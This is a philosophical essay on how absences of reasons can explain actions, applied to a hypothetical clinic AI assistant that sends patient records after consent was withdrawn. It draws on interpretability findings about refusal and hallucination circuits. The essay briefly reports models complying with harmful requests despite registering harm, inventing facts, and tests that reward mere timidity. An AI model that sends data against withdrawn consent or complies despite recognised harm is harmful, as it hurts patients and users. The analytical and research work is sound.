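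Training might therefore have strengthened a character the model plays rather than the model's sensitivity to particular reasons. Both explanations could be true, since a character can care about the right things. But they imply different behavior when the model stops playing the character. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when researchers asked what it thought than when they asked what Claude thought.

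Like tests that count only refusals of harmful requests, these would reward a model that had merely become timid. To rule this out, researchers could add matched scenarios in which a bold step is justified, such as interrupting a manager's holiday to report a real safety fault. In the clinic example, the seventeen-year-old's file serves this purpose, because an assistant that withholds it has not learned when a parent's consent lapses.

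If a model passed all these tests, its developers' reasons would still explain why it is sensitive to consent, just as a good upbringing explains why somebody is honest. But the critic could no longer say that the developers had responded on the model's behalf.

OpenAI is also moving toward teaching its models reasons. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI aims to explain through the new structure why a model should act as it does, and is exploring training methods that would help models understand the principles. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI wants models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining under human oversight, and that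 its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

The new version is based on faithfulness to what people intend and value, which brings it close to the tracking condition. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cheese experiment supports this worry. If every value in the document leads to the same answer, a model can learn the answer without learning which value matters.

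### Writing the reasons into the code

In all these experiments the reasons end up somewhere in a network's weights. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a system that keeps its reasons in a list of rules and consults them before every move. It uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which each rule links a fact to an action the fact favours, and a ranking determines which of two conflicting rules wins. A rule binds the agent if its fact holds and it contradicts neither the rules the agent is following nor any higher-ranked rule whose fact holds. A set of rules is "proper" if it contains exactly the rules that bind an agent who follows that set.

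Their example is a simulated agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It learns by trial and error to deliver quickly. It also has two moral rules, which are to wait if a person is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. Suppose one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent can reach the drowning person only by moving down onto the bridge, which would push the other person into the water.

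The program begins with labels for a person on the bridge and a person drowning, so both rules apply. It looks for a move that would satisfy both and finds none, because a rescue has to begin with moving down, which isn't possible while waiting. The agent hasn't yet learned to rank the rules, so there are two proper sets, one containing only the rule about waiting and the other only the rule about rescuing. The program picks one at random. If it picks the set with the waiting rule, it removes "down" from the available moves, and the agent stays where it is.

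A "moral judge", either a person or another program, then reports that the agent should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The program already has that rule, so it only adds a ranking of rescuing above waiting. The next time this happens, the rule about rescuing overrides the rule about waiting, so the only proper set contains the rule about rescuing, and "down" is the only move left.

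The random choice raises a problem that Horty's ranking doesn't solve. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the reasons in a situation sometimes fail to favour any single action. Choosing at random may then be acceptable. But the program also chooses at random when the reasons do favour one action and it hasn't learned the ranking, and the code doesn't distinguish the two cases.

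Baum and colleagues left the evaluation of their design to later work. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version. If the agent starts without a rule about drowning, it continues its delivery until the judge's correction supplies one. A filter on its moves keeps it from pushing people off the bridge, and a separately trained component carries out rescues. In the first experiments, the agent learned its rules from corrections and its behaviour conformed to them. Dargasz notes the limitation that the rules do not account for consequences or their probability.

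*Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025) shows how a program could derive new rules for cases that nobody entered. Suppose its only rule is to rescue villagers who are in danger from a flood. The program can infer that cracks in a dam are a reason to reinforce it if the cracks would cause the flood, reinforcing the dam would prevent the danger, and the point of a rescue is to end that danger. The last condition blocks bad inferences. A car slows down near children, but not to make them go away, so it should not infer a reason to keep children off the street. The derivation requires a correct model of what causes what, and so far Muskalla has worked it out only for cases without uncertainty.

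### Visible reasons and responsiveness

An engineer can tell from such rules what would have happened if nobody had been drowning, without using a probe or hundreds of test files. The reason the program reports is the one that restricted its moves. One correction also changes its behaviour in every later case with the same labels, whereas correcting a language model may take thousands of examples.

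All of this makes the program easier to inspect, but no more responsive to reasons. A network that made the same choices in the same circumstances within the bridge world would be equally responsive, even if nobody could interpret its weights. Outside that world, the program is much less responsive than a language model because it can react only to facts that have a label, so a person trapped in a burning hut on the shore would not change what it does.

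The labels also spare the agent the hardest part of the task, since somebody else has already determined that a person is drowning rather than swimming and that this kind of fact matters. The reasons are the judge's, because the rules come from the judge. If the judge had thought that waiting always takes priority, the agent would let people drown, and we could see exactly why in the code.

The clinic could combine the two approaches by having a language model read the file and label whether consent is in force. A fixed rule would then permit or block the transfer based on that label. The rule would guarantee that the transfer is blocked whenever the model registers a withdrawal, so the assistant could no longer fail in reactivity. But if the model missed a handwritten line on page 40 withdrawing consent, the rule would send the records, and the engineer would have to look for the fault in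 the model.

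## How the absence of a reason can be a cause

Carolina Sartorio's theory of free will, which she set out in her 2016 book *Causation and Free Will*, includes the claim that absences of reasons can be among the causes of what people do.

### Only actual causes matter

In *Précis of Causation and free will*, Sartorio (2018) holds that whether people act freely depends only on the actual causes of what they do, and on whatever makes those things causes. She takes this to be the lesson of Frankfurt's case, in which Black never steps in and so makes no difference to Jones's responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza draw a similar lesson, but they define responsiveness by what a mechanism would do in other circumstances. Sartorio objects that those circumstances, like Black, played no part in producing the act.

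*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) retells a case that seems to pose a problem for her view. Frank shoots his enemy Furt for revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five children to support. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy for similar reasons, but would have fired even if he had learned the same about his victim. If Frank was responsive to reasons and Insensitive Frank was not, and only actual causes matter, then the causes of the two shootings must differ. Yet both men seem to act from the same desire.

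Sartorio's solution is that the causes of an action include absences. Furt's not having five children is among the causes of Frank's shot, but not of Insensitive Frank's. She treats addiction in the same way. An addict and a non-addict may both take a drug because they strongly want it, but the non-addict is also responding to the absence of certain emergencies, such as a child choking in the next room. The addict would have taken the drug during many of those emergencies, so fewer of their absences, or none, are among the causes of what he does.

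Franklin's (2016) review of Sartorio's *Causation and Free Will* quotes her definition of sensitivity to reasons. Roughly, an agent is sensitive to reasons if she acts on the basis of the absence of sufficient reasons to refrain, for an appropriately wide range of such reasons. She may also act on the basis of reasons in favour. Acting "on the basis of" an absence means that the absence causes the action, and not by a fluke.

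In *Replies to Critics*, Sartorio (2018) says that her account goes beyond Fischer and Ravizza's test, although the two may look alike because we seem to learn which absences mattered by asking what the agent would have done. Ann, a prudent driver, keeps going along a clear road. She would slow down for an ambulance, but Sartorio thinks that Ann is also responding now to the fact that no ambulance is coming.

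It is harder to say what this extra claim means for a network. Suppose two assistants send the same file, but only one would have refused had there been a withdrawal. Their weights must differ, because only one has connections through which a withdrawal can lead to a refusal. This difference is actual, but no signal about a withdrawal passed through those connections on this occasion. We therefore need to explain how something that did not happen can be part of why the file was sent.

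### The test that theories of absence share

Sartorio does not rely on any particular account of causation by absence. The best-known account comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he later extended this to absences, to allow for cases such as a gardener whose failure to water the plants causes their death. In his later account, the absence of a certain kind of event causes an outcome if an event of that kind would or might have brought about something incompatible with the outcome. The gardener's failure counts as a cause because watering would have kept the plants alive.

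Phil Dowe denies that absences are genuine causes, but thinks that they can be "quasi-causes". Suppose an electrical fault caused a fire in a room without a sprinkler. The absence of a sprinkler quasi-caused the fire, because a sprinkler would have prevented it by interfering with the process that the fault began. The absence of a stuffed animal did not quasi-cause the fire, because a stuffed animal would not have interfered with that process.

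Helen Beebee also denies that absences are causes, but she thinks they can explain events. If Flora doesn't water her orchids, we can say that they died because she didn't water them. Beebee builds on Lewis's idea that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. When we cite Flora's omission, we give information about what would have happened in nearby possibilities, where she waters the orchids and they live.

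All three use much the same test, which is whether the missing thing would have prevented the outcome if it had been present. The assistant's outputs are partly random, so the test needs to allow for chance. Lewis did this for events by asking whether the outcome would have been much less likely without the cause. An unstamped withdrawal of consent would make an assistant that follows withdrawals much less likely to send a patient's file, but would hardly affect one that follows the "REVOKED" stamp. Both usually send the file when the patient has not withdrawn consent, but the absence of an unstamped withdrawal helps to explain this only for the assistant that follows withdrawals.

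The philosopher Derk Pereboom suggested that Sartorio speak of causal explanation by absences, which fewer people dispute, instead of causation. She accepted this, provided that such explanation keeps the connection between causes and moral responsibility. The choice of words matters little for the clinic, because the same experiment supports both the claim that the missing withdrawal caused the transfer and the claim that it explains the transfer.

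Franklin doubts that the test is enough for Sartorio's purposes. Sartorio infers that the absence of children helped to cause Frank's shot from the fact that he would have held back if Furt had children. But she has argued elsewhere that this sort of dependence does not always amount to causation, and she does not say when it does. This is a fair objection to a theory that is supposed to rest on causes alone. It is less damaging to the explanatory version, which claims only that the absence explains the shot, because the dependence itself can provide that explanation.

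### Clarke's objections and Sartorio's replies

Clarke (2018), in *Free will, causation, and absence*, asks whether these absences are still causes when there is a backup. Suppose a neuroscientist stands ready to make Frank choose to shoot, as Black did with Jones. Frank would then have chosen to shoot even if Furt had had five children, so the absence of that fact fails the shared test. Yet Sartorio's view requires the absence to be a cause, because she thinks Frank is equally free whether or not the neuroscientist is there.

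Clarke adds that in a similar-looking case, Sartorio herself denies that an absence is a cause. A man who sees a robbery decides not to phone the police. If he had picked up the phone, the robber's accomplice would have cut the line. Sartorio says that the man's failure to try did not cause the police not to be called. Clarke wonders why a backup would prevent this omission from being a cause but not prevent the absence of a reason from being one.

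Sartorio offers two possible answers without committing to either. On her reading of Dowe, an absence can be a cause if the missing thing would have interrupted the process that actually led to the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. The thought of Furt's children would have interrupted Frank's own deliberation, although the neuroscientist would then have started another process with the same result. But trying to phone the police would not have interrupted what the robbers were doing. Sartorio isn't sure that this difference should matter so much. She also suggests that choices differ from events outside the agent because people are disposed to respond to reasons and their absence, and a backup doesn't stop those dispositions from operating.

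The script that sends the clinic's records whenever the assistant declines is an easier case, because it acts only after the assistant has produced its output. If there had been a withdrawal, the records would still have left the clinic, but the assistant would not have issued the command to send them. The absence of a withdrawal therefore explains the command, even if it does not explain why the records left. A script that rewrote the assistant's activations would raise Clarke's problem in full. Anić and Pećnjak (2020), in *Free will, causation, and Sartorio's Causation and Free Will*, object more broadly that the features Sartorio attributes to causation cannot all be combined.

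Clarke's next objection concerns negligence, where someone overlooks a sufficient reason against what she is doing. She would also have overlooked certain other reasons had they been present, so their absence did not cause her action. But she was capable of noticing them, and Clarke thinks this capacity is part of what makes her free. If so, her sensitivity to reasons includes more than the actual causes of her action.

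Sartorio replied with an example in which she steps on your foot without noticing. If she would have carried on despite shouts and a flashing sign pointing to your foot, we have no grounds for saying she was able to notice. If a shout or a sign would have stopped her, their absence was among the causes of her step, and the causes therefore reflect her ability to notice. This reply works for a general ability to notice things, but it has the same weakness as the burning-house example in Fred's case. An assistant that would have registered a withdrawal written in capitals on the first page may be unable to register a handwritten one on page 40.

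Clarke also asks what makes it true that a missing reason would have changed what someone did. The natural answer is that the person has the capacity to recognize the reason and act on it. But then the person's capacities explain why the absence counts as a cause, and sensitivity to reasons again concerns what the person could do as well as what actually happened. Sartorio accepts that capacities may underlie the causal facts, but insists that they matter to freedom through what actually causes or explains the action. In her replies, she also considers whether capacities and causal facts both rest on something else.

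Cyr's *Review of Carolina Sartorio’s Causation and Free Will* describes Sartorio's position on this as unclear. In some places she allows facts about what would have happened to help ground freedom, and in others she says that the actual causes ground those facts. For a network, at least, the obvious candidate for the common basis is the weights and the way the network uses them. These determine both whether the assistant can respond to a withdrawal and whether the absence of one explains a particular transfer. This supports Clarke's suspicion that the theory has not eliminated capacities. It also means that a record of which signals passed through the network on one occasion would not be enough to tell whether the absence mattered.

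### Not recognizing a reason

Clarke draws a distinction that matters a great deal for systems without beliefs. If reasons are facts, acting for a reason presumably involves recognizing the fact, and by analogy, acting on the absence of a reason might involve recognizing that the reason is absent. A records clerk does this when she checks the file for a withdrawal, finds none, and sends it. But people rarely do anything like this; Ann, for example, does not go through a list of the vehicles that aren't coming.

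Clarke's alternative is that it may be enough not to recognize a reason. Another clerk sends the file without thinking about consent, though she would have stopped if she had come across a withdrawal of consent. Clarke suggests that this could be all the sensitivity to absences that free will requires, provided that the absence of the reason causes her not to recognize one, and that her not recognizing one causes what she does, each in an appropriate way.

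Failing to recognize a reason seems too weak a requirement, because it doesn't take beliefs and even a filing cabinet meets it. Sartorio discusses Carlos, who steals a library book partly because he does not believe that the theft would ruin his family. Carlos could have had that belief. But if the assistant can't have beliefs, it will lack the belief that a patient has withdrawn consent whatever her file contains. That lack cannot depend on whether she has withdrawn consent, so it fails Clarke's first condition.

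For a machine, we need to replace the absence of a belief with the absence of a state that the system sometimes has. Suppose three assistants each send the file of a patient who has not withdrawn consent, and none of the assistants has an active state that registers a withdrawal.

| Assistant | If the file had contained a withdrawal | If the registering state had been active |
|---|---|---|
| A | The state would have been active | It would have refused |
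| B | The state would not have been active | It would have refused |
| C | The state would have been active | It would still have sent the file |

Under Clarke's conditions, only assistant A sent the file because there was no withdrawal. Assistant B resembles a person Clarke describes whose conduct depends on her beliefs and desires, although these have lost all contact with reality. Clarke uses her to show that sensitivity to one's own mental states is not enough for freedom. Assistant C's output does not depend on the state at all. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, B fails in receptivity and C in reactivity.

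The engineer can check the first condition by adding a withdrawal to the file and the second by activating the state directly. If the assistant passes both checks, its lack of recognition plays the part Clarke describes, and nobody has to decide whether the assistant believes anything. Clarke's weaker condition therefore suits a machine, but it requires a capacity in place of a belief, and the engineer has to rely on counterfactual cases to establish that capacity. Sartorio could accept this, because she rejects such cases as an account of what sensitivity is, but not as evidence for it.

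### A network that declines by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in which an absence has this sort of role. They worked with features, which are patterns of activation that they extract from a network and label according to the text that produces them. They made up the name Michael Batkin and asked the model to say in one word which sport he plays. It apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

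The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Other features, which are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, switch this group on, so declining is the default. Features for familiar names and known answers switch it off. Let K be the strength of the familiar-name features, from 0 to 10, and C the strength of the "can't answer" features. A simple model of the circuit, with invented numbers, is

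C = 10 − K,

where the system declines if C is greater than 5.

| Question | K | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | 9 | 1 | "Basketball" |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | 0 | 10 | An apology |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | 6 | 4 | A paper he did not write |

The apology about Batkin closely fits Dowe's account. The features active in every conversation produce the apology, as the electrical fault produces the fire, and the familiar-name features correspond to the missing sprinkler. If K had been 9, C would have been 1 and the system would have named a sport. The researchers tested this by strengthening the familiar-name features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. The absence of familiarity therefore passes the shared test for causing the apology.

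A trace of the Batkin run alone would not reveal what familiarity would have done, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the computations that follow. The researchers found this out by tracing the run about Jordan, in which the familiar-name features were active. This is what one would expect if Dowe and Beebee are right that statements about absences are partly about other possible cases.

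In the run about Jordan, the familiar-name features suppress the "can't answer" features, which would otherwise have stopped the answer. Separate features connected with Jordan and with sport supply the word "Basketball". The answer still depends on an absence, since the "can't answer" features must be weak or inactive, but here the presence of the familiar-name features causes that absence. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features, the model sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

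The circuit misfired on the question about Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model credited him with a famous image-recognition paper that other people wrote. His name had activated some of the familiar-name features, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. In the invented numbers, lowering K from 6 to 2 raises C from 4 to 8.

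The model made up an answer because a familiar name had switched off its "can't answer" features. One could also say that it did so because nothing in it registered that it lacked the information. This explanation passes the shared test, since active "can't answer" features would have led to a refusal, but it leaves out why they were inactive. An engineer who heard only this explanation might try to create a new state, when the model already has one that familiarity can suppress.

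The reason for declining is that the model lacks the information to answer. A familiar name usually means that the model has some information, just as a stamp usually means that a patient has withdrawn consent. There was no reason to decline in Jordan's case, and the familiar-name features tracked this well enough. There was a reason in Karpathy's case, but the same features suppressed the response to it. The "can't answer" features were weak both times, but Clarke's first condition requires that they be weak because the reason was absent, which was true only in Jordan's case.

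The circuit also shows that Clarke's distinction depends on a system's default. A system that answers by default can answer merely because it fails to recognize a reason to decline, but one that declines by default needs an active state that roughly indicates that the reason is absent. Such a state is closer to Clarke's more demanding option, though on many theories it still isn't a belief.

The two-variable model leaves a lot out. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has "unknown name" features, which promote the "can't answer" features. Familiarity suppresses the unknown-name features too. Activating them for Jordan was apparently not enough to make the model decline. To get interesting effects, the researchers also had to change features by far more than the features normally vary, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

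### Later work on declining to answer

Other models have related mechanisms. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found directions that could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. These directions were found using the model before its chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening on activations can suppress a model's tendency to decline as easily as induce it.

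*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up on a small Google model, gives an example of the difference between familiarity and knowledge. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and interventions on its familiarity features still worked on this false information. The features therefore do not seem to depend on whether what the model has learned is true.

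But declining is not always a reliable default. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), researchers asked a model 400 questions about things that earlier work had classified as unknown to it. The model declined to answer only 132 of them without intervention, but 316 when the researchers added a direction for unknown things at high strength. This shows that adding the direction can make the model decline more often, but, as with other interventions of this kind, it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to decline.

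*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an admission of not knowing. The higher score predicted which of the two the model would write in 97.6 per cent of cases. Depending on the model, answering scored higher on 11 to 41 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

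In all ten models, the parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. The parts that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the effect. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened these later parts, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Even strengthening these parts a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

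Unlike in the Karpathy failure, the signal for declining stayed on in these cases, but other signals outweighed it. The forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 per cent accuracy, but the model declined only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Given this result and Nguyen and colleagues' interventions, it is risky to infer that a model failed to register the problem because it made up an answer.

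None of this work establishes a default-refusal circuit for harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for declining out of ignorance and declining for safety. Adding either direction affected both how often a model refused and the reason it gave. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, which then trigger a refusal. A helpful reply to a harmless request depends partly on the absence of such triggers.

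If the clinic's assistant handles withdrawals of consent as Claude 3.5 Haiku handles harm, it will send a file unless it detects a reason not to. A developer could reverse this default by making the assistant hold back every file until it detects valid consent. That would protect a patient whose consent form is missing, but it might not protect one who signed a form and later withdrew her consent, because the signed form could switch off the new default as Karpathy's name did.

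## Where absence fails to explain a failure to respond

When the clinic's AI assistant sends the records of a patient who has withdrawn consent, someone may say it did so because it did not believe the patient objected. This could be a good explanation if a clerk had sent them, but it works badly for a system without beliefs. The speaker can fix much of the explanation by referring to something other than belief.

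### A belief that is never there

In everyday English, "she did not believe the patient objected" usually means that she believed the patient had no objection. If the assistant has no beliefs, the sentence is false of it on this reading. The sentence can also mean only that she lacked the belief that the patient objected, which is true of any system without beliefs, even when that system refuses.

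Suppose the engineer collects 100 files that contain a withdrawal and runs each one once at a temperature of zero. The numbers are invented.

| | Refused | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the patient objects: present | 0 | 0 |
| Belief that the patient objects: absent | 77 | 23 |
| State that registers withdrawals: active | 76 | 4 |
| State that registers withdrawals: inactive | 1 | 19 |

The belief was missing in all 100 runs, so its absence can't explain why the assistant sent 23 of the files and held back the others. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) give a general reason for this in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*. They think we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a difference between the causal histories of the two. In one of their examples, the twins Roger and Giles go to sea, and only Giles eats fresh fruit and vegetables. Roger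 gets scurvy and Giles doesn't. Roger's lack of fruit explains this difference, but it couldn't if Giles had gone without fruit too.

Comparing the assistant with a clerk is not enough to defend the original explanation. The clerk read the same file, believed that the patient objected, and held it back. The assistant had no such belief, so the belief does mark a difference between them. But Lavelle and colleagues also describe a test for such claims, called difference closure, in which we make the history of what happened like the history of the alternative and check whether the alternative then results. Nobody can give the assistant the clerk's belief without turning it into a different kind of system. And since the assistant held back 77 files without any beliefs, a belief can't be what it needed to hold back this one.

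The state that registers withdrawals was active in nearly all the refusals and inactive in 19 of the 23 transfers, so its absence could explain those 19.

An earlier event may also be a better explanation. In another example from Lavelle and colleagues, Clover leaves the milk out and it spoils. She always puts it back in the fridge, but that morning a phone call about a job interview distracted her. The milk spoiled because she didn't put it back, but it is perhaps more informative to say that it spoiled because of the call. Similarly, if the assistant failed to register the withdrawal because the clinic's scanner cut off the bottom of a page, the scanner is what needs repair.

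### A state that is there but has no effect

In four of the runs, the assistant registered the patient's withdrawal and sent the file anyway, so a failure to register the objection does not explain these transfers. Real models fail in this way too. For example, Llama 2 complied with harmful requests even though its harm signal was high.

The speaker may reply that something else must have been missing, such as a working connection between registering a withdrawal and refusing. But the clinic's assistant refused 76 times after registering a withdrawal, using the same weights, so a connection that is missing altogether can't explain the four transfers. It could explain the behavior of a system that registered every withdrawal and never refused. That system would lack something present in a copy that refused after further training on medical records.

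The difference may instead be something that was present. Perhaps a staff member had marked those four requests as urgent, and the mark outweighed the withdrawal. Lavelle and colleagues point out that we can turn any such contrast around. If an urgent mark explains why the assistant sent four files, the lack of a mark explains why it held back the other 76. They conclude that potentially half of all causal explanations cite absences. Here, though, the lack of a mark explains only why the assistant held files back, and its failures to do so are explained by a mark that was present.

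Some cases are mixed. Lavelle and colleagues suggest that life may have evolved on Earth and not on Mars both because conditions here favoured it and because conditions there prevented it. Likewise, in the four runs, the assistant's state might have been weaker than usual and the requests more insistent.

### When a filter decides

Other software can determine where the records go, like the script that sends them whenever the assistant declines to. Suppose the clinic's supplier has placed a filter between the assistant and the mail software, and the filter turns every reply about an approved insurer into a command to send the file. The assistant's failure to register the withdrawal then resembles the failure of Daisy's housekeeper to water her plant. He admits that he didn't water it but denies that this killed it. Daisy had overwatered the plant for months, and it had a fungal disease that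 kills plants whether or not anyone waters them.

A filter can also produce a refusal. If it intercepts every request that mentions an insurer and returns a stock apology, the staff may conclude that the assistant noticed the withdrawal, although the network never received the file.

As with the script, the explanation may still hold for what the assistant itself did, depending on exactly how the filter works. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, describes two cases that differ in a similar way. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dries up and dies. In one version, Bertha would have poured acid on the plant if he had watered it. Barry's failure still seems to have caused the death, perhaps because death by acid would have been a different event. In the other version, he was supposed to turn on a sprinkler that would have broken down before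 any water reached the plant. The plant would have died the same death even if he had turned it on, and it is less clear that his failure caused it.

The filter that rewrites replies is like the broken sprinkler, since the mail software would have sent the same message at the same moment. A program that sends insurers any outstanding files at midnight is more like Bertha. The insurer would have received the records eventually, but the message sent at three in the afternoon still depended on the missing state. The speaker therefore has to say whether the explanation is about the insurer having the records, the message being sent at three o'clock, or the command the assistant wrote. An engineer can usually find out what the assistant itself did by reading the network's output before it reaches the filter.

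### More absences than anyone wants

Theories of absence share a test on which an absence matters if the missing thing would have prevented the outcome. Far too many absences pass. By this test, the records went out because the manager didn't walk in and stop the transfer, because the power didn't fail, and because the Queen of England didn't telephone to forbid it. Weslake, in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*, credits Sartorio with naming this the Queen of England problem.

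The problem also arises inside the network. The assistant would presumably have refused if the state that registers instructions for making a bomb had been active. The inactivity of that state therefore passes the test, just as the failure to register the withdrawal does, and so does the absence of every other state that can trigger a refusal.

David Lewis accepted that all such absences are causes and thought most of them merely not worth mentioning. For example, an absence of nerve gas is keeping you alive, but there is rarely any point in saying so. McGrath replies that this misdescribes what people think. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water her plant either, and people sincerely deny that he had anything to do with its death. She argues that Helen Beebee's appeal to explanation instead of causation has the same problem, because we learn as much from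 Carlos's failure as from Barry's about what would have saved the plant.

Some philosophers select absences by how close the missing event came to happening. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, mentions her own proposal that omitted events count as causes if they are close enough to actuality. McGrath considers a similar idea and rejects it. In the counterexample, Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water Alice's plant because he wants to see it die, and he doesn't water it. Alice's neighbour Andrew very nearly walks past her window, where he would have seen the drooping plant and broken in to water it. Andrew comes much closer to saving the plant, but Larry's failure is the one that causes its death. An engineer who looks for the state that came closest to triggering a refusal could be misled in the same way. That state might be one for financial fraud, which was slightly active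 because the file mentioned an insurer.

McGrath instead uses norms to select which omissions are causes. She proposes that an omission causes an outcome if it would have been normal, by some standard that actually applies, for the missing event to prevent that outcome. She uses "normal" to mean what is supposed to happen, which may differ from what usually happens. Barry was supposed to water the plant because he had promised to. The standard needn't be moral. Alarm clocks are supposed to ring, so a clock's failure to ring can cause its owner to be late. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2017) also argue in *Cause by Omission and Norm* that norms solve the problem of selection, and they support this with experiments.

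The clinic's assistant is most like the alarm clock, because it has made no promises. What the assistant is supposed to do depends mostly on what its developers built it to do. If they built it to check for consent, the state that registers withdrawals of consent is supposed to be active when it reads this patient's file, and the state that registers bombs isn't. In that case, the proposal correctly picks out the absence of the first state.

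But suppose the developers had sold the assistant as a program for sorting mail and never meant it to check for consent. By their standard, nothing was missing. The clinic's own rules might supply another standard, and on McGrath's view, violating one standard is enough to make an absence a cause. A habit can also set the standard. Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, and when he forgets and the plant dies, his failure is a cause because he had always come before. Similarly, if the assistant had caught the last fifty withdrawals of consent, its failure to catch the next one might count as a cause.

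If the developers' standard is the only one, they could stop the missing state from being a cause by rewriting a document, without changing the weights. McGrath would accept this sort of result, because she thinks that causation by omission is itself partly normative and can depend on a promise made long ago and far away. This is hard to accept as an account of what made the assistant send the file. More plausibly, norms guide which of many true explanations we choose to give.

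An engineer can narrow the choice without appealing to norms by asking why the assistant sent this file and held back the previous one. The state that registers withdrawals was active for the previous file, while the state that registers bombs was active for neither, so only the first state's absence could explain the difference. Lavelle and colleagues treat their nerve gas example the same way. The absence of nerve gas explains why we are alive if we are being compared with people who are dying of it, but not if no comparison has been specified. Norms still have some influence, because people tend to compare a failure with a case in which the system did what its developers intended. But once the engineer has chosen the comparison, the developers' wishes no longer affect the answer.

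### The Prince of Wales and his biscuits

Sartorio raised a further difficulty, called the Prince of Wales problem. The Prince has promised to water the Queen's plant. He eats biscuits instead, the plant dies, and he gets a stomach ache. If he had watered the plant, he would not have eaten the biscuits or had a stomach ache, so his failure to water the plant appears to have caused the ache. And if he had not eaten the biscuits, he would have watered the plant, so eating them appears to have killed it. Both results seem wrong. The appeal to norms doesn't obviously help, because he was supposed to water the plant.

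Suppose the assistant sends the records with a covering letter that gives the wrong date of birth. If it had registered the withdrawal, it would have refused to send them, and there would have been no letter. Its failure to register the withdrawal therefore passes the test as a cause of the wrong date. An engineer who used this test to diagnose the assistant's mistakes could blame one missing state for almost anything it did after missing a withdrawal.

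One might exclude these cases by requiring a cause to be neither too specific nor too general for its effect, but Weslake shows that this requirement is hard to state. On this requirement, eating biscuits is too specific to have killed the plant, because the plant would have died however the Prince had avoided watering it. Not watering the plant is too general to have caused the ache, because he could also have avoided watering it by going to the theatre. But "nobody watered the plant" is more general than "the Prince didn't water the plant", and is also enough for the plant to die. A rule that favours the more general cause would therefore exclude the Prince's failure to water the plant as well as his eating biscuits. One can always construct a still more general condition that is sufficient for the effect by adding alternatives.

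Weslake's solution is to accept that the odd claims are true but treat them as bad explanations. The Prince's failure to water the plant is a bad explanation of his stomach ache because the connection depends on how he happened to spend the afternoon. Likewise, the assistant's failure to register the withdrawal is a bad explanation of the wrong date in the letter. Suppose the letter gave the wrong date in only one of the 19 runs in which that failure occurred. The failure then goes with sending the records much more reliably than with getting the date wrong, and whatever made the assistant misread the date explains that mistake better.

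Maslen (2020), in *Causation, absences, and the Prince of Wales*, defends the idea that causes are what outcomes depend on. She argues that the Prince's eating the biscuits and his not watering the plant have a common cause, such as a decision. It would be hard to stop the Prince from eating without changing his decision about the plant. In software, the engineer can easily delete the covering letter and leave the command to send the file, and the records still go out. Writing the letter therefore did not cause the transfer, even if the assistant would never have both refused and written a letter in the same run.

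### Absent compared with what?

An activation is never missing from a network the way a letter can be missing from a file, because the network computes some number at each point whatever the input. To test what an activation contributes, researchers replace it with another value, the baseline, which stands for its absence, so what counts as absent depends on the baseline they choose.

A toy network refuses to send a file if a certain activation is at least 4 and otherwise sends it. For this patient's file, in which the withdrawal is handwritten, the activation is 2, so the network sends the file.

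| Value put in place of 2 | Where the value comes from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switching the activation off | Sends the file |
| 3 | Average for all files with a withdrawal | Sends the file |
| 4.5 | The same file with the withdrawal typed out | Refuses |
| 5 | Average for harmful requests | Refuses |

If the engineer only sets the activation to zero, she finds that nothing changes and may conclude that the activation has nothing to do with refusing. But she has only tested whether the 2 that was there made a difference. To test the claim about absence, that the activation fell short by 2, she has to add the missing 2.

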